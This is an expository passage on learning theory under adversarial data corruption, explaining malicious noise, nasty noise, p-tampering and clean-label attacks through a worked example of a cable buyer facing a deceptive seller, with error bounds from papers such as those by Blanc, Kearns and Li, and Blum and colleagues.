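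They did find a general way to make fast learners more robust. It takes a method that learns from *s* honest examples, runs it many times on fresh batches of *s*, and keeps the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on a separate test batch. Most batches will contain false examples, but if the rate of false examples is no higher than about (ln *s*)/*s*, a few will be clean by luck. With batches of 100, that rate is 4.6%, and about nine batches in a thousand are clean. The test batch may contain false examples too, but not enough to make a bad hypothesis look better than a good one.

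### Why the worst case is a single frequent one

The argument with two cables works because the cables differ at only one load, and that load comes up often. Suppose instead that loads could take any value, that a tenth of them fell evenly between 0.5 and 0.6 tonnes, and that the deceiver matched the honest records throughout that range. The buyer would again see equal numbers of breakages and holds, but could compromise on "breaks from 0.55 tonnes". This is wrong about only half of the range whichever cable it is, so the error would be 0.05. Empirical risk minimisation might not find this compromise, because every breaking point in the range contradicts about the same number of records.

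With ten standard loads there is nothing to split. Blanc calls a common case, such as 0.5 tonnes, "heavy" and shows that fixed rules do worse than rules that answer at random only because of heavy cases. If no single case is common, the learner can toss a coin for each case in advance and use the results as a fixed rule, because the lucky and unlucky tosses nearly cancel out over many rare cases.

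Blanc adds that in practice a learner might as well memorise the labels of heavy cases. A buyer who has often seen the cable carry 0.5 tonnes on the job could do this, but a buyer who has only the corrupted file could not, because they cannot tell from the file which label is correct.

### Answering by chance

A *randomised hypothesis* can choose its answer to each case at random, with a stated probability. Suppose the buyer's rule predicts "breaks" at 0.5 tonnes with probability one half and gives the undisputed answers at the other loads. Whichever cable it is, the rule is wrong half the time on the tenth of loads that are 0.5 tonnes, so its error is 0.05. This halves the buyer's worst-case error, though the buyer has learned nothing more about the cable.

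No other probability does better. If the rule says "breaks" with probability *p*, its error is 0.1(1 − *p*) for the weaker cable and 0.1*p* for the stronger one. The two always add up to 0.1, so the larger is at least 0.05. In general the floor for randomised hypotheses is

½ · η/(1 − η).

The same hypothesis can also serve as a forecast, which is more sensible than tossing a coin to decide whether to hang a load. Blanc compares it to a weather forecast, where a probability is more useful than a plain yes or no. A buyer who reads that a 0.5-tonne load has an even chance of breaking the cable will not hang it.

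This second lower bound on the error explains why texts disagree about the highest tolerable corruption rate. Some give ε/(1 + ε) and others give 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is nearly twice as high when ε is small. Setting ε equal to ½ · η/(1 − η) and solving for η gives the second formula, so it is the same bound for learners that may randomize their answers.

| Error the learner must stay below | Limit on η for fixed rules | Limit on η for randomised hypotheses |
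|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 28.6% |

This bound does not hold for hypotheses that answer by chance, although Kearns and Li remark that all their results do. At a rate of 9.1%, the coin-tossing buyer has an error of 0.05 in both situations, well below 0.1. The same coin toss also gets around their construction with four cases.

### From six sevenths to one half

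A buyer who knows which two cables are in question can easily see where to toss the coin, but a learner facing a large set of candidate rules has to find the right probabilities for every case from the corrupted sample alone. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues made the first progress on this in 1999. According to Blanc, they could get close to the floor only with a sample larger than the number of possible cases. That is feasible for the ten loads, but cases described by thirty yes-or-no attributes would require more than a billion examples. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they got the error down to 6/7 of η/(1 − η), which is about 0.086 in the cable example instead of 0.1. They asked whether a sample of reasonable size could also bring it down to one half of η/(1 − η).

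In April 2026, Blanc proved that for any small margin τ, his learner achieves an error of at most ½ · η/(1 − η) + τ using on the order of *d*/τ² examples.

His learner looks for a randomised hypothesis that passes a test against every candidate rule. For each candidate, the test divides the sample into records that agree with the rule and records that don't. The hypothesis passes if its expected number of mistakes on the agreeing records is at most half the number of disagreeing records.

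The learner doesn't know which candidate is the target, but the hypothesis has passed the test against every candidate, so it has passed against the target. The target agrees with every genuine record and disagrees with at most η*n* records, all of them false. The hypothesis therefore makes at most η*n*/2 expected mistakes on the (1 − η)*n* genuine records. This limit equals the floor. In the cable file, "breaks from 0.5" disagrees with 100 records, and the coin-tossing rule makes 50 expected mistakes on the rest, which is the most the test allows. The rule also just meets the limit for "breaks from 0.6".

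Blanc writes the test as a loss function. Let *y* be +1 for a record that says "broke" and −1 for one that says "held", and let *c*(*x*) be the candidate's answer in the same notation. The hypothesis gives each case a number *h*(*x*) between −1 and +1 and answers "breaks" with probability (1 + *h*(*x*))/2. The loss is the average over the sample of

*c*(*x*)*y* · (2 − *h*(*x*)*y*) − *h*(*x*)*y*.

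For a record that agrees with the candidate, this quantity is four times the probability that the hypothesis gets the record wrong, and for one that disagrees, it is always −2. The hypothesis therefore passes the test whenever the average is zero or less.

Blanc must still show that some hypothesis passes against every candidate at once. The loss is linear in *h*, meaning that a mixture of hypotheses has the average of their losses, so Blanc can use John von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory. In the game, the learner picks a hypothesis and an opponent picks a candidate to make the loss as large as possible. The theorem implies that the learner does equally well moving first or second, as long as both players may mix their choices. Blanc therefore only needs to find a good reply to any mixture of candidates the opponent has already announced, which is much easier.

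The reply depends on how the announced candidates vote on each case. Let *t* be their average vote, from −1 if all the votes are "holds" to +1 if all are "breaks". The loss is at most zero if the learner chooses *h*(*x*) between 2*t*/(1 + *t*) and 2*t*/(1 − *t*). If two thirds of the votes are "breaks", then *t* is 1/3 and the learner must choose *h*(*x*) between 1/2 and 1, which means answering "breaks" with a probability of at least 75%.

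If the learner copied the vote, it would say "breaks" only 67% of the time, so it has to lean further towards the majority. Blanc's learner draws seven candidates at random from the mixture and follows their majority with probability 16/19, and otherwise follows a single candidate. With two thirds of the votes for "breaks", it says "breaks" about 80% of the time. A majority of five would not lean far enough when the vote is nearly even. Because the number is fixed at seven, the majorities form a set of rules whose VC dimension is still proportional to *d*, so a sample of moderate size is enough for the result to carry over to new cases.

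Choosing at random among the candidate rules can't always reach the floor, as an example adapted from Blanc shows. A buyer believes that exactly one of ten suppliers makes bad cable. The file covers all ten equally often, and every record is marked "good". The bad supplier has stopped delivering, and a deceiver wrote all its records, which make up a tenth of the file. If the buyer must always blame one supplier, even one picked at random, the deceiver can make sure the bad supplier is the one the buyer blames least often. The buyer then wrongly rejects at least a tenth of new deliveries on average, whereas the floor is about 5.6%. A buyer who could say that none of the ten is bad would make no mistakes about new deliveries.

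The learner is also practical to run if the ordinary problem of minimising disagreements is easy to solve. It starts with any candidate, then repeatedly finds the candidate against which its current hypothesis does worst and shifts the mixture towards that candidate. Each search is a weighted empirical risk minimisation, and the learner takes on the order of 1/τ rounds.

### Learners that see only one kind of example

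All these limits assume that the learner sees both positive and negative examples. Some learners use only one kind. For example, a buyer might keep only the records of cables that passed. Kearns and Li found that such learners tolerate much less corruption.

For example, a buyer might stock one main type of cable and eleven special batches, knowing that the main type is safe and that exactly one batch is not. The buyer's file contains only passes. In the honest data, 90% of passes are for the main type and 1% are for each of the ten safe batches. The seller invents passes for the unsafe batch until it appears as often as each safe batch. The eleven batches then look the same in the file, although the seller has added only ten false records for every 1,000 genuine ones, a corruption rate just under 1%.

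Kearns and Li require low error on positive cases and on negative cases separately. If the buyer rejects all eleven batches, the error on safe cable is 10%. Any batch the buyer trusts may be the unsafe one, in which case the buyer is wrong about all the unsafe cable. A buyer who trusts one batch at random is right ten times out of eleven, so the theorem applies only to learners that must be more reliable than that. If the buyer had kept the failures, the genuine ones would all have been from the same batch.

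In general, suppose there are *t* disputed cases like these batches, and each candidate rule labels a different one negative and the rest positive. The learner then tolerates a rate of false examples below ε/(*t* − 1), compared with roughly ε when it sees both kinds of example. The number *t* is at least the VC dimension, so richer sets of hypotheses are more vulnerable.

The gap between learning from positive examples alone and learning from both positive and negative examples is clearest for rules that depend only on how many of *n* yes-or-no attributes a case has. If the desired error is ε, no learner can tolerate a false-example rate of ε/(*n* − 1) from positive examples alone. Kearns and Li gave a simple learner that uses both kinds of example and tolerates a rate of ε/8 however large *n* is. For each number of attributes, it counts the positive and negative examples with that number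 and predicts the label with the larger count. With 100 attributes and a desired error of 0.1, this learner tolerates a rate of 1.25%, while a learner that sees only positive examples cannot tolerate even 0.11%.

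## A deceiver who sees the data before corrupting it

Under malicious noise, chance decides which records the seller may replace. A seller who can read every record in the buyer's finished file before choosing which to rewrite has more freedom. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) models this stronger deceiver.

Under *nasty noise*, the source first produces a complete honest sample. The deceiver knows the target, the source and the learner's method. It reads the sample and replaces any examples it chooses with arbitrary ones. The number it replaces varies from sample to sample, like the number of heads when a coin that lands heads with probability η is tossed once for each example. The cases below ignore this variation and let the seller change exactly a share η of the file.

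### Fifty records instead of a hundred

The honest file has 100 breakages at 0.5 tonnes. If the seller changes 50 of them to "held", the file shows 50 cables that broke at that load and 50 that held. If the cable really broke only at 0.6 tonnes or more, a competitor could produce the same file by changing 50 of the 100 "held" results at 0.5 tonnes to "broke". A buyer who uses a fixed rule therefore again faces an error of 10%, but the seller has altered only 5% of the records, compared with the 9.1% required under malicious noise.

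The seller needs fewer false records when it can destroy true ones. Under malicious noise, most of the genuine breakages at 0.5 tonnes stay in the file, and the seller has to match each of them with a false record. Under nasty noise, each rewritten record counts twice, because the file loses a true breakage and gains a false "held".

A nasty seller with a rate of 10% can go further and rewrite all 100 records at 0.5 tonnes. The file then fits the rule "breaks from 0.6" perfectly, and a buyer who reads it load by load will find no contradictory results.

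Blanc recounts the argument for the general bound, which mixes two targets that disagree on a share 2η of cases. Whenever a disputed case appears in the sample, the deceiver tosses a fair coin and changes the label if it lands heads. This changes half the disputed labels, a share η of the total, so the deceiver stays within its allowance. The disputed labels then split evenly whichever target is true. If all the disagreement concerns one common case, such as a load of 0.5 tonnes, a fixed rule must get that case wrong for one of the targets, and its error is then 2η. For fixed rules, Bshouty and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee an error below 2η on any non-trivial set of hypotheses.

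Counting disagreements achieves this error, given enough examples. As under malicious noise, the chosen rule disagrees with at most η*n* of the *n* records in the corrupted file. The honest file differs from the corrupted one in another η*n* records, and the rule may be wrong on all of those too. It is therefore wrong on at most 2η*n* records in the honest file, which was a random sample of the source. The errors must be counted in the honest file because the seller chose which genuine records to remove, so those that survive are no longer a random sample.

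A learner can reach an error slightly above 2η, but it needs many examples. *Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise* (2025) studies learners whose examples are comparisons between items. In that setting, the deceiver changes slightly fewer than half of the disputed labels, and the learner needs at least on the order of η/Δ² examples to detect the difference and reach an error of 2η + Δ.

### When only the labels can change

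The seller's 50 alterations changed only results, not loads, so the attack works just as well under *nasty classification noise*, where the deceiver sees the whole sample but may change only labels.

The deception works even if the seller never sees the file. Suppose the seller bribes the testing clerk, before any tests take place, to toss a coin after each breakage at 0.5 tonnes and write "held" if it lands heads. The clerk will falsify about half of those records. Learning theorists call this weaker model *agnostic noise*. The deceiver chooses in advance a labelling, possibly random, that differs from the target with probability at most η, and the learner receives ordinary random cases with those labels.

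Texts on agnostic learning often report an error of η where this bound gives 2η. According to Blanc, this is because many of them measure the learner's error against the corrupted labels, and by that measure empirical risk minimisation already reaches about η. In the cable case, either rule would disagree with about 5% of the bribed clerk's future records. But the buyer needs to know whether the real cable will hold, and the wrong rule is mistaken about that for 10% of loads.

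### What randomised answers can recover

If the buyer predicts by coin toss at 0.5 tonnes, the error again halves, to 5%, which here equals η. Bshouty and colleagues had already shown that η was a lower bound on the error of randomised hypotheses under nasty noise, but for more than twenty years nobody knew whether the best possible error was η, 2η or something in between.

Blanc settled this question in 2026. The answer depends on whether the learner knows how often each case comes up.

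| What the deceiver may do | Best error, fixed rules | Best error, randomised hypotheses | Both at η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace examples that chance selects (malicious) | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Change labels of its choice | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |
| Replace examples of its choice, source known to learner | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |
| Replace examples of its choice, source unknown | 2η | 1.5η | 10% and 7.5% |

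The figure of 1.5η comes from the same learner that Blanc built for malicious noise. On average, it makes at most η*n*/2 mistakes on the genuine records that survive. It may also be wrong about all η*n* records that the deceiver removed, for an expected total of at most 1.5η*n*.

An example adapted from Blanc's proof shows why a learner that doesn't know the source can't improve on this. A buyer uses 83 types of hook. Each type is either safe or unsafe, and any combination is possible. Honest tests cover the types in proportion to real use. Of 1,000 such tests, 90 are of type A, 100 are of type B and ten are of each of the other 81 types. A seller with a corruption rate of 10% replaces all 100 tests of type B with ten false results for type B and 90 false results for type A.

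The buyer now has 180 tests of type A, half passes and half failures, and ten consistent results for each of the other 82 types. Nothing in the file distinguishes type B from the 81 types with genuine results. The buyer's best choice is to believe the results for all 82 and toss a coin for type A. Type A makes up 9% of real use, so the coin toss adds 4.5% to the error. Type B makes up 10%, and the buyer is wrong about all of it, which brings the total error to 14.5%. With more types of hook, the total approaches 15%, or 1.5η.

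### Why knowing the source helps

A buyer who knew how often each type of hook is used would expect about 100 tests of type B and notice that the file contains only ten. The buyer could then toss a coin for type B as well as type A. That gives an error of 9.5%, which is below η, whatever the truth about the two types.

Blanc turns this kind of suspicion into a count. For each candidate rule, the learner works out how much of the sample the deceiver must have altered if that rule were the target. Every record that disagrees with the rule must be false. If some group of cases is more common in the file than in the source, the surplus must come from the deceiver too. The learner combines the two by taking

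(share of the file that disagrees with the rule or belongs to the group) − (share of the source that belongs to the group),

and uses whichever group, from a suitably limited collection, makes the result largest.

For the true rule for the hooks, with type A as the group, the ten false records of type B and the 180 records of type A make up 19% of the file. Type A makes up 9% of the source, so the difference is 10%, exactly the share the seller altered. If type B's ten results were genuine, the same calculation would give 9%.

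The learner then looks for a randomised hypothesis whose error against each candidate is no larger than that candidate's count. Here it would believe type B's results with probability 55%, which gives an error of 10% if they are false and 9% if they are genuine. Apart from sampling error, the true target's count can't exceed the share that the deceiver altered, so the learner's error can exceed η by only a small margin.

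The surplus matters most when the false records have believable labels. If the seller replaced the tests of type B with correct tests of other types, the true rule would fit every record, and only the unusual mix of types would reveal the tampering.

The learner can use a list of unlabelled cases instead of a complete description of the source, provided the list is an honest random sample and somewhat larger than the labelled one. The buyer could use a log of which hooks the workers took from the store, even though it doesn't record whether they are safe, as long as the seller can't access it.

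When the deceiver can change only labels, the mix of cases in the file is genuine, so the file itself is such a list. The best error is therefore η here too.

Among fixed rules, counting disagreements is optimal under malicious, nasty and agnostic noise, so it can be used without knowing which kind is present. Blanc's randomised learners have lower error, but Blanc also proved that no single randomised learner can reach the best error under both malicious and agnostic noise. The learner built for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise, since it guarantees an error of about 1.5η under the other two models, which still beats every fixed rule. Nobody yet has a fast method for reaching η against a deceiver who may replace whole examples, even when the source is known.

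### Does it help to have read the file?

The bribed clerk, who never saw the data, did as much damage as the seller who read every record. Blanc and colleagues conjectured that oblivious deceivers, who don't see the data, can always do as much damage as adaptive ones, who do, and proved it for two special cases. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved it for every type of corruption that can be defined by giving each change a weight and setting a limit on the total. These include adding examples, removing them, changing their labels and replacing them.

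Their remedy starts with a method that works on *n* examples against a deceiver who must commit to a plan before the sample exists. To protect the method against a deceiver who reads the sample first, the learner collects a much larger sample and runs the method on *n* examples picked from it at random. The deceiver can read the larger sample but doesn't know which examples the learner will pick, so it can't fit its changes closely to them.

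The equivalence holds even though no single advance plan can imitate everything that a deceiver who has read the file can do. Blanc and Valiant give the example of a fair coin and a deceiver who may change half of the recorded tosses. After reading the record, the deceiver can change the less common result to the more common one, making the record all heads half the time and all tails the other half. A deceiver with one fixed plan can't do this, because its tosses would be independent, but it can choose at random between a plan that produces only heads and one that produces only tails. Blanc and Valiant proved that, when the learner picks its examples at random, some random mixture of advance plans always comes close to imitating the deceiver who has read the file. At least one plan in the mixture must then do about as much harm as the mixture does on average.

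The larger sample needs on the order of

*n*⁴(ln *k*)²/τ⁴

examples, where *k* is the number of forms the deceiver can give any one example, including its original form, and τ is the difference in the method's performance that the learner will accept. If the deceiver can only change labels, *k* is 2. Even then, with *n* = 100 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 480 billion records before any constant factor. The theorem is therefore a statement of principle more than a recipe for a buyer with a thousand records, although Blanc and Valiant do suggest that practitioners try random subsampling.

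Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Suppose a buyer wants to know how many different reels of cable a seller owns, and each delivery comes from a reel picked at random. The buyer can estimate the number from how often the same reel turns up twice. If there may be up to a million reels, on the order of a thousand deliveries is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the seller withholds some share of the reels according to a plan made in advance. But a seller who reads the delivery records can delete the few repeats, and Blanc and Valiant proved that the buyer then needs on the order of a million deliveries.

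They conclude that keeping a data set secret adds little robustness, as long as the learner can get more data. This doesn't hold for every task. Later work found one with infinitely many possible cases that a learner can solve from a finite sample when an oblivious deceiver adds examples, but not when an adaptive deceiver does.

### Learners with limited time

For a learner with unlimited computing time, the choice between malicious and nasty noise changes the best error by a modest factor. But a learner with limited time might have a fast method under malicious noise and none under nasty noise. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied learners whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of a case's description. They found that whether nasty noise is harder for these learners depends on whether the source is known.

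If the learner has to work for any source, the two models are nearly equivalent. A fast learner with error ε under malicious noise can be turned into a fast learner under nasty noise with an error of about

ε(1 − η) + η.

Putting in the best error for fixed rules, η/(1 − η), gives 2η, and putting in half of that gives 1.5η.

The proof deals separately with the nasty deceiver's two advantages. The first is that the deceiver can remove examples. Removing half of the tests at 0.5 tonnes leaves the file that would have come from a yard where 0.5-tonne loads are rarer. A learner that works for any source also works for that yard, and using its rule at the real yard adds at most η to the error. The second advantage is that the deceiver has read the sample, which random subsampling counters.

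Reducing the learner's chance of failure proved harder than expected. With honest data, a learner can do this by splitting its data into batches, learning a rule from each and testing the rules on a batch it has kept back. A deceiver who has read all the data can coordinate its changes across the batches. Blanc, Huang and colleagues give an example in which the usual procedure fails, and they found another procedure that works.

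The result is very different for a learner that only has to work for one known source, and it depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given the output for a randomly chosen input, any fast program has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a common candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography assumes they do.

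If one-way functions exist, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any number *r*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a learning problem that a fast learner can solve to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no fast learner gets even 51% of new cases right under nasty noise at rate η/*r*.

Their construction hides a secret key in the data. The labels of some cases spell out a coded version of the key, with many cases for each binary digit. The labels of the other cases depend on the key but look random to any fast program that doesn't have it. To predict those labels, the learner must recover the key.

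The code uses only words that consist mostly of zeros. A nasty deceiver can therefore change the few ones to zeros, and the learner sees only zeros whatever the key was. A malicious deceiver can only add false zeros beside the genuine examples of a one, not remove them. The learner infers from the contradiction that someone has tampered with that digit. It treats the digit as missing, uses the code to make a short list of possible keys, and tests each key on the remaining cases.

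### Ignoring contradictions

Many learners ignore such warnings. A learner *ignores contradictory examples* if adding two records of the same case with opposite labels never changes its conclusion. Empirical risk minimisation does this, apart from how it breaks ties, because the pair adds exactly one error to every rule's count.

For these learners, the gap on a known source is at most a factor of two. Blanc, Huang and colleagues proved that if a fast learner of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, some fast learner has nearly the same accuracy under nasty noise at any fixed fraction of η below one half. A malicious deceiver can imitate a nasty one by adding two false records for each record the nasty one would alter. To turn "0.5 tonnes, broke" into "0.5 tonnes, held", the seller adds two records that read "held", one to cancel the genuine breakage and one to replace it. Similarly,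 adding 100 records to the cable file produces the same tie as rewriting 50.

The factor of two can't be improved if one-way functions exist. The problem with the hidden key shows that a learner that notices contradictions may tolerate far more malicious noise than one that ignores them, but that problem is artificial. Blanc, Huang and colleagues leave open whether noticing contradictions gives a learner this advantage on any natural problem.

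## Misleading with true examples only

Looking for contradictions doesn't help a cable buyer whose seller shows only true records. The seller can't make the true rule fit those records worse than another rule does, and can only withhold the evidence against a false rule and hope the buyer picks that rule.

### Replacing records when chance allows

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, studied a restricted form of malicious noise, which they call *p-tampering*. The deceiver still controls each example with probability *p*, but may replace it only with a correctly labelled example that the honest source could have produced. The deceiver knows the examples so far but not future ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues call such attacks "defensible", because the deceiver can always claim that the data are genuine.

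Suppose a buyer receives only 15 records, each from a test at one of the ten loads, chosen at random, and takes the lowest load with a recorded breakage as the breaking point. The buyer will be wrong about 0.5 tonnes if none of the 15 tests was at that load. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The seller knows that the buyer's next load will be 0.5 tonnes and wants to raise that chance.

Mahloujifar and colleagues found a general method for doing so, which they call a biasing attack. After each record, the deceiver works out how likely the learner is to end up wrong about the chosen case if all the remaining records are honest. Write *g*ᵢ for this probability after *i* records. In the cable example it starts at 0.21, rises to 0.23 if the first record is at some other load, and falls to zero as soon as a record at 0.5 tonnes enters the file. When record *i* falls into the deceiver's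 hands, the deceiver rejects it with probability

(1 − *g*ᵢ) / (2 − *p* − (1 − *p*)*g*ᵢ₋₁),

draws another from the honest source, and applies the same test to that one, until a record passes. With *p* = 0.1, the seller rejects a first record at 0.5 tonnes 58% of the time and a first record at any other load 45% of the time.

This preference is mild, but it makes the overall effect easy to calculate. Let μ be the learner's original chance of error on the chosen case. For a learner that always draws the same conclusion from the same file, the attack multiplies the probability of every complete sample that would mislead the learner by 1/(1 + *p*μ − *p*), and makes all other samples less likely. In general, the chance of error rises by

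*p*/(1 + *p*μ − *p*) × ν,

where ν is the variance, from one honest sample to another, of the learner's chance of getting the case wrong. If each sample leaves the learner either definitely right or definitely wrong, ν is μ(1 − μ). With *p* = 0.1 and μ = 0.2, the variance is 0.16 and the chance of error rises by about 1.7 percentage points, to 21.7%. A learner that ignores its data and tosses a coin has a variance of zero, so the deceiver gains nothing.

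The formula guarantees a minimum gain against any learner, but a deceiver who knows the learner's method can often gain more. The seller could replace every 0.5-tonne record they get the chance to alter. Each record would then be at that load with probability 0.09 instead of 0.1, and the buyer's chance of seeing none would be 0.91¹⁵, or about 24%.

Deceivers can rarely calculate *g*ᵢ exactly but can estimate it by generating many possible continuations of the sample, running the learner on each and counting the errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that such estimates give almost the full gain in reasonable computing time.

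They also considered *p*-resetting, in which the deceiver may only discard an example and accept whatever the source produces next. The guaranteed gain is *p*ν/(1 + *p*μ), or about 1.6 points with the same numbers. Resetting needs little extra data, so a seller with *p* = 0.1 could fill a file of 1,000 records from about 1,100 real tests. Earlier researchers had studied the same attack on Bitcoin, where someone who controls a share of the computing power can discard an unwelcome block to influence random numbers drawn from the chain.

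### Why the buyer can still learn the rule

A seller who can only substitute true records can't stop a buyer with enough records from learning the cable's breaking point. Suppose the buyer receives 1,000 records and the seller may replace each with probability 0.8. At least 100 original records will almost certainly remain, which is enough to rule out every wrong rule. The seller's replacements are also true, so they can't rule out the right rule. A buyer who picks any rule that fits all 1,000 records will therefore almost certainly pick the right one.

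Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a general version of this for every *p* below 1. It applies when some hypothesis fits the source perfectly and enough honest data would rule out every inaccurate one. The deceiver can make the learner collect more data but can't impose a minimum error. But a deceiver who can use false labels and controls about half the examples can make every label random and the data useless.

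This result is consistent with the success of the biasing attack, which increases an existing chance of error. With 100 records instead of 15, the buyer's chance of seeing no test at 0.5 tonnes is about 3 in 100,000. A seller who replaces every 0.5-tonne record they get the chance to replace raises that chance only to 8 in 100,000.

### Choosing which records to replace

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared two deceivers who may replace the same share of the sample. Learning still succeeds when the deceiver must commit to replacing an example before seeing it, because the examples left alone are still a random sample of the source. It can fail when the deceiver reads each example before deciding whether to replace it.

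Their proof applies almost exactly to the cable example. The seller replaces each of the 100 tests at 0.5 tonnes with a true test at another load. The file still has 1,000 records, all true, but none at 0.5 tonnes. If the cable instead held at 0.5 tonnes and broke only at 0.6 or more, a competitor could produce the same file by replacing the 100 tests at 0.5 tonnes. As with false records, a fixed rule then has an error of 0.1 in one of the two situations, a coin toss has an error of 0.05 in both, and a longer file doesn't help.

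A seller limited to true results has to replace all 100 records to make the two situations look identical, whereas changing 50 was enough with false results. In general, a deceiver who replaces a chosen share η of the examples with true ones can force an error of η on fixed rules, half the 2η possible under nasty noise. The deceiver can't force more, apart from sampling error, because a rule that fits the corrupted file can be wrong only about the honest records that the deceiver removed.

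Choosing the examples helps a deceiver even more when the target is a single case. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that raise the chance of error on that case from any non-negligible level to nearly 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these attacks substitute correctly labelled examples for on the order of √*m* of the *m* training examples. For a sample of 10,000, √*m* is 100, or 1% of the sample.

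### How the buyer fills the gap

The seller can drop the 100 records instead of replacing them, since either leaves the same gap. Whether this deceives the buyer depends, as before, on how the buyer chooses between rules that fit the data.

| How the buyer treats the untested load | Error if the cable breaks from 0.5 | Error if it breaks from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the cable holds until a recorded breakage | 0.1 | 0 |
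| Assumes that it breaks above the heaviest recorded hold | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The cautious buyer in the second row knows no more about the cable than the others. But no selection of true records can make this buyer overestimate it, because that would require a record of the cable holding at 0.5 tonnes or more, and no true record shows this. A competitor could still make the buyer reject a stronger, sound cable by removing the tests at 0.5 tonnes from that cable's records, but that mistake does much less harm than a dropped load.

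Another buyer might estimate the breaking point as halfway between the heaviest recorded load that the cable held and the lightest that broke it. With the honest file, this gives 0.45 tonnes. If the seller removes the tests at 0.5 tonnes, the estimate rises to exactly 0.5, so the buyer still expects the cable to break at that load. To mislead this buyer, the seller must also remove the tests at 0.6 tonnes, which raises the estimate to 0.55 but means removing 200 records instead of 100.

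All these buyers take the file at face value, and one who asked why nobody had tested at 0.5 tonnes might conclude something else.

### Adding true records

A seller who can't remove anything from the file may still be able to add to it. Blum and colleagues studied a deceiver who knows the honest sample and the next case, and may add any number of correctly labelled examples. They call a case *attackable* if the deceiver could add examples that would make the learner wrong about it. The *attackable rate* is the probability that a new case is attackable. It is never lower than the learner's ordinary error, because the deceiver may add nothing.

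This deceiver can't mislead the cautious cable buyer, because extra true records can only raise the heaviest recorded hold towards the real breaking point. They can correct the buyer's mistakes but not create new ones. Blum and colleagues proved the same for a broad family of problems in which the learner gives one of the two labels only when every rule that fits the sample agrees on it. They also found a learner that this deceiver can't mislead for every set of hypotheses with VC dimension 1.

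With other sets of hypotheses, how the learner chooses between rules that fit the data can determine whether true examples can mislead it. In a version of one of their examples, a buyer believes that a hoist either shakes dangerously within a single band of speeds or never does. In fact it never shakes, and every test at a random speed reads "steady". A buyer who assumes the shortest band that fits the tests will conclude that there is no such band, and no true test result can change that conclusion.

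A buyer who assumes the longest band that fits will believe the hoist shakes in the widest gap between tested speeds. After many tests even the widest gap is narrow, so this buyer's error is small too. But a competitor who knows the speed of the next job can add genuine steady tests in all the other gaps until the gap containing that speed is the widest. The buyer will then wrongly refuse the job. The competitor can do this for any untested speed, so if speeds can take any value, the attackable rate is 1.

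For some sets of hypotheses, true examples can mislead a learner no matter how it chooses among the rules that fit them. Blum and colleagues proved this for *linear classifiers*, which separate the two labels with a straight line or a flat surface, whenever cases have two or more measurements. For three measurements, their proof places every case on the surface of a ball. The target labels a cap of that surface positive, including the cap's circular edge, and all the honest examples lie on that edge.

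The deceiver draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at the chosen case. It then adds as many points from the second circle as there are honest examples. These added points lie outside the cap, so their true label is negative. The learner gets positive points on one circle and negative points on the other. It has no way to distinguish which circle the honest examples came from, so it can't determine the right label for the point where the circles touch, and any learner gets that point wrong half the time.

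The construction places the honest cases exactly on the boundary between the labels. If a clear gap separates the positive and negative cases, a learner can succeed, but the number of examples it needs may grow exponentially with the number of measurements.

Even a single added example can mislead a *support vector machine*, a popular learning method that chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the two labels, much as the halfway buyer does with loads. When cases have many measurements, a new case is usually far from every example in the sample. The deceiver can therefore add one correctly labeled negative example just across the real boundary, closer to a chosen positive case than any positive example is. The machine then moves its boundary and labels the chosen case negative.

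If the deceiver may add at most *t* examples, every set of hypotheses with finite VC dimension *d* becomes learnable again. An attackable rate of ε takes at most *dt*/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and some problems require that many. Blum and colleagues' learner divides the sample into 10*t* + 1 blocks, learns a rule from each and takes a majority vote. The deceiver can corrupt at most *t* blocks, so the vote can be wrong only if the rules from at least 4*t* + 1 uncorrupted blocks are wrong. This also works if the added examples are false, so when the number of additions is limited, requiring them to be true doesn't make the worst case fundamentally easier.

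### Extra true data and the best learners

A deceiver with no particular case in mind gains little by adding true examples if the learner accepts any rule that fits the whole sample. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, proved that such a learner's expected error stays on the order of

*d* log(*n*/*d*)/*n*

with *n* honest examples, however many true ones the deceiver adds after seeing them. The honest examples still rule out inaccurate hypotheses, and the additions never rule out the target.

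More refined learners can do worse. The *one-inclusion graph* algorithm achieves the best possible expected error on honest data alone, which is on the order of *d*/*n*, without the logarithm. Its guarantee requires the new case to be interchangeable with the examples in the sample, so that any of them was equally likely to be the one to predict. A deceiver who adds examples after reading the sample breaks this symmetry. Larsen and colleagues constructed a problem with VC dimension 1 in which *n* added examples, all true, raise the algorithm's error to 1/4.

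The other known optimal methods take a majority vote among rules learned from large parts of the sample. The deceiver can remove their advantage over simpler learners by adding a fixed number of examples, however large the sample. Larsen and colleagues don't know whether any learner can keep an error of *d*/*n* against this deceiver. In every case they constructed, a majority vote among all the hypotheses in the set makes no errors, so these cases show weaknesses in particular algorithms rather than a limit on all learners.

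The one-inclusion graph algorithm is optimal again if the deceiver must choose its additions before seeing the honest sample. Blanc and Valiant used random subsampling to protect learners from deceivers who have seen the data, but that method doesn't settle the question here because it requires far more data, and the advantage at stake is only a logarithmic factor.

### How much a targeted deceiver can achieve

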